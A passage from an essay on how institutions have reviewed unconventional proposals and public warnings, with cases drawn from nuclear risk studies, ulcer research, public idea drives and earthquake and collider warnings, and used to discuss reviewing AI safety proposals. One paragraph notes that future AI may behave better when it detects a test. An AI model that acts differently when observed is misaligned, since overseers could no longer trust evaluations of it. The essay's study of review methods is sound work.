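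Critics attacked the Reactor Safety Study at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, challenged it at book length in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). In July 1977 the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review, which Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) delivered fourteen months later. The seven-member panel included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticised the study, and Walter Loewenstein from the electricity industry's research institute, so neither side could easily say that the panel had been biased against them from the start.

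Lewis explained the verdict on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report episode *Nuclear Reactors*. His group commended the method and had no reason to think that Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk, but it was sure that he had "greatly understated the uncertainty". This was much more useful than a yes or no, because the NRC could act on each part separately.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told staff to send out the study only with Lewis's review and the new statement attached. This is a good way to handle a flawed but valuable document, and journals could do the same with an unconventional paper.

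Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the fuel melted. The containment held, so the accident belongs in the second row of the table. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. According to ANS, the study had identified key weaknesses behind the accident.

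The critics were therefore right about the summary, the peer review and the uncertainty. Three Mile Island also made the study's risk estimates look too low. Rasmussen's team had put the chance of melted fuel at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident. At that rate, the chance of at least one such accident by then was about 2.5%.

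The industry's research institute had argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Even if the rate of melting were four times the study's estimate, the chance would rise to only about 10%. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it gives little support to the institute's view.

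These faults did not justify abandoning probabilistic risk assessment, and investigators of the accident recommended using it more. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used the method to do so. In 1995, 20 years after the original study, a policy encouraged its use throughout nuclear regulation. The NRC now calls it "one of our most powerful tools". The partial meltdown probably did more than any reviewer to speed up its adoption.

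### The ulcer story, with dates

In the popular account of how bacteria were found to cause ulcers, the medical establishment laughed at two Australian outsiders for years, until one of them drank a flask of the bacteria and proved everybody wrong.

In 1979, Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor there, joined him in 1981. The next year they examined 100 patients, found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers (sores just below the stomach), and grew the bacteria in the laboratory. Most specialists blamed ulcers on acid. Drugs that reduced acid healed the ulcers, but they usually came back after patients stopped treatment.

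Some of the popular story is true. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected Marshall's submission to its annual meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. Many specialists were dismissive. In 1984 Marshall drank the bacteria and became ill.

But *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published letters from Marshall and Warren in June 1983 and their full paper a year later. Researchers in other countries soon found the same bacteria. Their claim was unconventional, but Marshall and Warren worked within medicine, as doctors at a teaching hospital with patients, laboratories and colleagues.

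Those who doubted that bacteria cause ulcers also had good reasons. A 1954 American study of more than 1,000 people had found no such bacteria in the stomach. The bacteria might have been settling in tissue that was already damaged, and most people who carry them never get an ulcer. Marshall's experiment on himself gave him an inflamed stomach but no ulcer, so it didn't settle whether the bacteria cause ulcers.

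A clinical trial could test whether bacteria cause ulcers, because if they do, killing them should stop ulcers from returning. Marshall, Warren and colleagues reported a trial of 100 patients in *The Lancet* in 1988. Within a year, ulcers came back in 84% of healed patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who had lost them. The researchers assigned the drugs at random, but they couldn't randomly decide whose bacteria would disappear, so something else about the patients who lost the bacteria might have helped prevent their ulcers from returning.

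An Austrian trial in 1993 removed most of that doubt. All 104 patients took an acid-reducing drug, and a random half also took antibiotics. Ulcers returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the others. In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacteria. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

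Official American advice came less than eleven years after the first letters and about five years after the 1988 trial. Five years seems too long after such a large effect, and the delay hurt patients whose ulcers kept returning. But for much of the 1980s, the doubters were waiting for evidence that didn't exist yet.

John Lykoudis, a family doctor in the Greek town of Missolonghi, fits the popular story much better. He began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958 and treated thousands of patients. An American journal rejected his paper, a disciplinary committee fined him, and he died in 1980, before Marshall and Warren had published anything. He seems to have been broadly right. But he never ran a controlled trial, so other doctors had no good way to tell his treatment from the many useless ones that patients also praised. It's hard to blame them much for ignoring him, although somebody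 with a hospital and a research budget could have run the trial.

### Which of these does AI safety resemble?

| | Cryptography | Nuclear power | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an error shows | When somebody finds an attack, perhaps after decades | Perhaps only in a rare accident | Often within a year or two of a trial starting |
| Who pays for testing | Mostly the attackers and their employers | Government and industry | Research funders and drug companies, with some risk to patients |
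| Is there a decisive test? | Yes for a break, no for security | No for the overall risk | Often, for a specific treatment |

A proposal to control an AI much more capable than people is most like the nuclear case. The disaster it should prevent hasn't happened, nobody can test the proposal in a trial, and a mistake might be discovered only when it is too late to fix. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, which multiplied six probabilities, has the same form as a path through Rasmussen's tree. But Rasmussen had decades of records on pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable records for superintelligent systems, which may be one reason the reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed so widely.

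Other proposals make a claim specific enough to attack, such as Thornley's about which options an agent will choose. One good counterexample can refute such a claim, whoever finds it. But experts mostly don't look for one, because they get little credit for refuting a stranger's safety plan, whereas cryptographers have a strong incentive to attack a NIST finalist because breaking one earns them a reputation. ARC got around this by having its own staff look for counterexamples. Paying other people to publish them might also work, and could cost less than paying for new proposals.

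Researchers can also run trials on today's models, as Thornley's co-authors and AE Studio did. A trial of antibiotics was useful to doctors because next year's patients would have much the same stomachs and bacteria. Next year's AI may differ from this year's in ways that matter, and it may behave better when it detects a test. A good result on a current model is therefore useful, but it is a less reliable guide to future models than the antibiotic trial was to future patients.

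Most large proposals contain parts of each kind, so reviewers should judge the parts separately. A trial could test the security variable in *Moti's Journey*. Critics could try to refute the claim about siblings and betrayal, which would probably take them about an afternoon. A committee, preferably including a known critic, would have to decide when people should step back and trust Moti. If its members can't estimate how likely Moti is to fail, they should say so in the first paragraph, as prominently as the Rasmussen report compared reactor risks with meteorite strikes.

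## How have institutions handled ideas and warnings sent in by the public?

Cryptographers, nuclear regulators and medical journals mostly judged ideas from professionals. Governments and companies have sometimes asked the public for ideas instead, and then had to sort through tens of thousands of them. Scientists have also had to decide how to answer people who warned of a coming disaster.

### 110,000 ideas for the Navy

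The Naval Consulting Board, led by Thomas Edison, brought together prominent inventors and engineers to advise the US Navy. After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the public sent the board and the Navy about 110,000 ideas, many of them meant to defeat German submarines. The board's office dealt with about 600 letters on its busiest day.

By June 1917, eight examiners and twelve office staff were sorting the ideas. Junior examiners passed anything with any merit to senior examiners, who sent the best ideas to the board's expert committees. Committee members wrote comments, and the full board voted on whether to pay for an experiment. About one idea in 1,000 reached a committee. The Navy put one idea into production, and engineers developed several others that might have come into use later.

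The board estimated from samples that three quarters of the ideas were amateurish attempts by people who knew little about the subject. Another 16% were old or no better than existing equipment, and 7% were impractical. Very few of the writers seemed crazy. Most wanted to help, like the miner past 70 who sent a sketch of an unsinkable ship. But they often named a goal without saying how to reach it, and they kept sending the same ideas. Whenever newspapers reported a sinking, the examiners could predict a wave of proposals for nets and plates to protect ships.

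The Navy was partly to blame for the poor quality of the suggestions. Censorship kept technical details out of the newspapers, which were most inventors' only source of information. After the board published bulletins about the submarine problem, it received fewer worthless suggestions, and the overall quality improved slightly. Even the board's members thought they would have invented more if they had known what the Navy needed.

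France seems to have done much better. Its inventions office found 781 of 35,313 ideas (2.2%) ready for immediate use. The office had facilities for testing ideas, which the American board lacked. But being ready for use is also an easier standard than going into production.

At first the board told inventors exactly why it had rejected their ideas. They wrote back to argue, and the correspondence grew so large that the board stopped giving reasons. Talking in person worked better, and many inventors who visited the office laughed and left once an examiner had explained the problem. Only people who lived nearby could visit, but video calls now remove that limit if someone has time to make them.

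### A written answer for inventors

From 1975 to 1997, the US government's Energy-Related Inventions Program (ERIP) offered anyone a free, confidential evaluation of an energy invention. The standards agency NIST evaluated the inventions, and the Department of Energy gave grants to most of the inventors NIST recommended.

*A Comparison Group Analysis of DOE's Energy-Related Inventions Program* (Brown, Curlee and colleagues, 1993) describes how the program reviewed submissions. NIST first rejected those that had nothing to do with energy, lacked detail or contained an obvious technical mistake. It also rejected proposals to invent something, a rule that would have excluded *Moti's Journey*. Experts then read each remaining submission, one after another. If it still looked promising, at least one evaluator studied it in depth and could contact the inventor with questions. Inventors who failed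 at this last stage received a copy of the evaluation report.

A rejection that gave reasons could help an inventor improve an invention. One inventor designed a clock that showed the cost of running an electrical appliance, calculated at a fixed electricity price. After a reviewer objected to the fixed price, he let users set it themselves, though he still sold the clock mostly to friends and neighbours.

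NIST's *Energy Department to Evaluate Promising Energy Technologies* gives a final count of 33,430 requests, of which NIST evaluated 15,948 and recommended 741. It also reports that over 500 inventions received support and reached the market, which looks too high. In *The Energy-Related Inventions Program*, Braid, Brown and colleagues (1996) could find only 144 on the market by the end of 1994, out of 609 recommended by September 1993. They also report that 78% of recommended inventors got grants. At that rate, about 580 of the 741 would have been funded, so the figure of over 500 may count all inventions that received support, whether or not they were sold.

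Evaluating submissions carefully is expensive. According to Braid and colleagues, the programme had received $124 million by 1994, and about half of it went on technical evaluation. If that share held throughout, NIST spent about $62 million evaluating roughly 31,000 submissions, or $2,000 each. This works out to about $100,000 for every invention it recommended, more than the average grant of $78,000.

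Giving reasons also caused the same problem the Navy had. More than 40% of the inventors who failed at the last stage appealed, and many kept protesting for years. Some asked their representatives in Congress to pressure NIST.

### What did the reviewers miss?

ERIP is the only one of these programmes with anything like a study of good ideas that reviewers turned away. Brown and colleagues considered studying the inventors who had failed at the last stage. They thought these inventions might be no worse than the successful ones, since reviewers' judgements vary by more than the small gap between the two groups. They decided against it because contacting these inventors would have led many of them to reopen their cases, so the programme did not learn how many mistakes it had made.

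They instead surveyed 179 inventors whose work NIST had judged technically sound and commercially promising but not useful enough for saving or producing energy. Of the 79 who replied, 24 were already selling their inventions by the year they applied. Four of the other 55 (7%) made a first sale later, compared with 18% of the inventions NIST had recommended. Only one of those four inventions, a roll of sticky yarn for sealing cracks, stayed on sale for more than a few years.

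This suggests that NIST didn't miss many commercial successes in this group, but the test was fairly easy to pass. More than half of the inventors didn't reply. Inventors whose work was recommended also usually received a grant, so their better record could be due to the money as much as to NIST's judgement. And nobody followed up the thousands of inventions that NIST had rejected as technically or commercially weak, where its worst mistakes would be.

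### 123,000 ideas for an oil spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig left an oil well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which was responsible for the well, asked the public for help and received about 123,000 ideas. Some 80,000 were for stopping the leak and 43,000 for cleaning up the oil.

By the 2010 BP oil spill, US officials already had a system for comparing products offered to help with spills. *During the Chaos of Oil Spills* (2016), from the US ocean agency NOAA, traces it to a 1994 spill in Puerto Rico, where salesmen came to the command post promising that their products would fix everything. A group of officials worked out a rough way to compare the products, and others later turned it into a standard system. When BP's commander complained in 2010 that he couldn't keep up with the offers, Ed Levine of NOAA could suggest the system immediately.

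At BP, one person began by recording the public's oil clean-up ideas from phone calls and emails. BP later had a team of 14 and a four-stage evaluation, according to IMechE's *BP's oil cleanup website raises 120,000 ideas*. People could follow their submissions on a website. Cortez and Rowe, who helped run the programme for BP, report in *Alternative Response Technologies* (2012) that the team tested or closely evaluated about 100 ideas and recommended at least 45. NOAA says responders used about 30.

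Several of the best ideas came from other trades. A machine from the car-wash industry could clean 600 feet of floating barrier an hour. A distributor in Illinois saw large sand-cleaning machines on the news and suggested a smaller one, made by a lawnmower company, for beaches that were hard to reach. Because the equipment already existed, the team could try it on a beach. Testing also revealed some failures, including a supertanker converted into a giant skimmer.

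| Programme | Received | Passed first sorting | Tested or studied in depth | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Consulting Board | about 110,000 | about 110 | no full count | 1 |
| ERIP | 33,430 | 15,948 | 1,709 | at least 144 by 1994 |
| BP, cleaning up oil | 43,000 | 470 | about 100 | about 30 |
| BP, stopping the leak | 80,000 | no count | no count | none credited |

About one in 200 submissions to ERIP was used, compared with one in 1,400 clean-up ideas sent to BP and one in 110,000 submissions to the Navy. For ERIP, "used" means that the invention reached the market. ERIP probably did best partly because inventors had to supply enough documentation to pass the first check, and partly because it could wait years for a product to succeed.

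BP's engineers designed the cap that stopped the leak, but hundreds or thousands of people had sent in similar ideas, according to Federal News Network. An outsider's idea can therefore be correct and still not help. ARC's contest also drew mostly familiar ideas.

Many of these people never learned that they had been right. In the forum discussion *Deep Water Horizon Oil Leak in the Gulf* (2010), a submitter posted BP's standard reply, which put his idea in one of three categories, "Already Considered/Planned, Not Feasible, or Not Possible", without specifying which. The first would suggest that his idea was good, while the last would mean that he had made a serious mistake. *Deepwater Horizon Response* (2018), a California State Lands Commission presentation on the clean-up programme, lists feedback to submitters among the programme's achievements. Telling each submitter which category applied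 would have made that feedback far more useful with almost no extra work.

### An earthquake on a named day

Institutions have more reason to answer warnings than to answer ideas for inventions, because ignoring a correct warning may lead to deaths, while ignoring an invention usually means missing an improvement.

Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, believed that his laboratory work on breaking rocks showed how to predict some earthquakes. He and William Spence of the US Geological Survey forecast a catastrophic earthquake off Peru, near Lima. *The Politics of Earthquake Prediction* gives the date as 28 June 1981, and The Christian Science Monitor's *The perils of predicting earthquakes* reports that Brady also named 10 August and 15 September. Their proposal was unconventional, but *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010) points out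 that both men belonged to the mainstream of earthquake science.

Peru's government asked the United States to assess Brady and Spence's earthquake forecast. In January 1981 the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, an expert panel that advises the Geological Survey, questioned the two men for two days and found nothing in their theory or data to support it. In AIP's interview *Lynn Sykes*, Sykes, a council member, recalls that the Survey had wanted a forum for dealing with people who made public predictions.

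Many Peruvians kept worrying after the hearing. Spence withdrew his support only when the smaller shocks that he and Brady expected before the great earthquake didn't occur. The great earthquake never occurred either. The hearing gave Peru's government a reasoned answer months in advance, but the forecast's test seems to have done more to change Spence's mind. A safety proposal could include a similar test by naming an early sign that would show its author to be wrong.

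The political scientist Richard Olson and his co-authors thought the council's side had behaved badly and, according to *Historical Seismologist*, saw the case as an example of the hostility scientists often show towards work that challenges accepted ideas. Perhaps it was, but hostile experts can still be right. Brady and Spence got to present their evidence to people who knew the subject, an opportunity that most people who submit outside proposals don't get.

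The council has also had a sensible rule that members who take part in a working group don't vote when the council evaluates that group's results, according to the U.S. Geological Survey.

### Answering too late

Nine years later, a forecast by Iben Browning, a real outsider, caused more trouble. KBIA's *30 Years Later* (2020) describes him as a self-proclaimed climatologist. He forecast a major earthquake around 3 December 1990 near New Madrid, Missouri, where several very large ones had struck in 1811 and 1812. Science Musings (1990) explained that the Sun, Moon and Earth would be in line on 3 December, with the Moon unusually close, and that Browning thought the resulting tides might set off a dangerous fault.

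Iben Browning put the chance of the earthquake at 50% in a video interview advertised in regional newspapers. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) includes the advertisement. Spence, the paper's first author, had previously backed Brady.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely this was. Suppose a damaging earthquake strikes the area once a century, and that tides like these come six times a year. Even if every damaging earthquake happened during such a tide, a century would contain 600 tides and one earthquake:

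$$\frac{1}{6\times 100}=\frac{1}{600}\approx 0.2\%$$

To defend his 50% estimate, Browning would have had to explain why this tide was about 300 times as dangerous as the others. A seismologist could have published this argument on the day the forecast first made the news.

The council did not reject the forecast until October, according to LibreTexts' *Memories of the Future*, and press coverage continued after that. By December, some schools and factories were closing and many families had left the area, Science Musings reported. No earthquake came. The area had a real earthquake risk, so it was reasonable for people to stock up on emergency supplies, but the closures were mostly waste. A two-day closure in a school district with 5,000 pupils loses 10,000 pupil-days of school, whereas ten experts could spend two weeks on an answer and use only 100 working days.

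Experts have reasons not to reply publicly at first. Many forecasts attract no attention, and a reply might publicize them. An institution could avoid this by preparing its answer early and publishing it when people start to act on the warning.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any machine before it. As its builders prepared to start it in 2008, a few people warned that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, and Luis Sancho, a writer, asked a court in Hawaii to stop it. Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his work on chaos theory, made a similar argument in Europe.

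Their warning had some basis in physics. Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the collider could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, by a process Stephen Hawking had proposed in 1974, but nobody had seen a black hole evaporate. If Hawking was wrong, a black hole might settle inside the Earth and grow.

Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied with an argument that didn't depend on Hawking. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. When one with energy $E$ hits a proton at rest, the energy available to make new particles is about $\sqrt{2Emc^2}$, where $mc^2$ is the energy in the proton's mass. For a cosmic ray of $10^{17}$ electronvolts, this gives

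$$\sqrt{2\times 10^{17}\times 9.4\times 10^{8}}\approx 1.4\times 10^{13}\ \text{electronvolts}$$

which is the energy that the LHC's designers were aiming for. CERN's safety group estimated that nature had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, which is still here.

The argument's weak point is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep most of the ray's speed. It could cross the whole Earth in about 0.04 seconds, too quickly to absorb much. A black hole made in the collider could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, because the two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel out. Even a fast black hole would slow down inside the Earth if it had an electric charge, but a neutral one might not.

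In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano fixed the argument in a paper of roughly 100 pages. Cosmic rays also hit white dwarfs, the remains of old stars, which pack about as much matter as the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth and are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If such black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano also used neutron stars, which are denser still. This left only black holes that would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth before the Sun died.

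The court in Hawaii dismissed the lawsuit because it had no jurisdiction, so it never judged the physics. Physicists gave the critics a reasoned answer instead. The critics hadn't shown that the collider was dangerous, but the reply that finally resolved their worry was much stronger than the simple argument from cosmic rays. The collider has since run for years without harm.

### When the argument might be wrong

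*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano, speaking in Oxford about the risk, mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$. That is far less than the chance of winning a one-in-a-million lottery six times in a row.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider to explain what is wrong with such numbers. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. But the theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

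$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a million. These numbers are invented. The total is

$$10^{-40}\times 0.9999+10^{-6}\times 10^{-4}\approx 10^{-10}$$

The result would be virtually the same if the expert had said $10^{-20}$ or $10^{-100}$ instead of $10^{-40}$, because almost all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

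The critics may still have been wrong. A flawed safety argument isn't evidence of danger, and the chance of disaster may be tiny even without the argument, though it is very hard to say how tiny. If the chance of a flaw were one in 100 and the chance of disaster after a flaw were one in 1,000, the total would be one in 100,000. Among 8 billion people, that is an average of 80,000 deaths, compared with less than one for the first set of numbers. Ord and colleagues give a good reason to distrust the expert's figure, but their formula can't produce a better one unless somebody can estimate the other two probabilities.

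A second safety argument can reduce this kind of risk, but adding decimal places to the first can't. If two arguments each have a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster is possible only if both are, the $10^{-10}$ in the first example falls to $10^{-14}$. This works only if the flaws are independent. The evidence from white dwarfs doesn't assume that black holes evaporate, so it wouldn't be affected if Hawking were wrong about that. But a mistake about whether dense matter stops a black hole could invalidate both the white dwarf and neutron star arguments.

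The same goes for Tom's safety theorem, where nearly all the risk lies in his assumptions about the harm score.

### Which warnings should get an answer?

Experts can't reply at length to everyone who predicts the end of the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. One of its examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA dismissed warnings from Roger Boisjoly and other engineers. One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anybody could then stop anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies partly that we should consider who is raising the alarm. It adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

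Credentials alone are a poor guide to which warnings deserve a hearing. An institution that relied on them would have heard Brady, who was wrong, and ignored Browning, whose forecast most needed a public reply. It would do better to also consider how many people are likely to act on a warning and how much an expert could establish in a day. Browning's forecast would have ranked near the top on both. The collider warning needed far more than a day's review, but it concerned the possible loss of everyone on Earth, and the doubt about Hawking's theory was real.

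Publishing an answer that took a lot of work can also reduce the work needed for later ones. In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga described a kind of black hole that he thought Giddings and Mangano had overlooked. They published a short reply the same month arguing that his scenario was inconsistent, and could refer to their earlier, longer paper for most of the physics.
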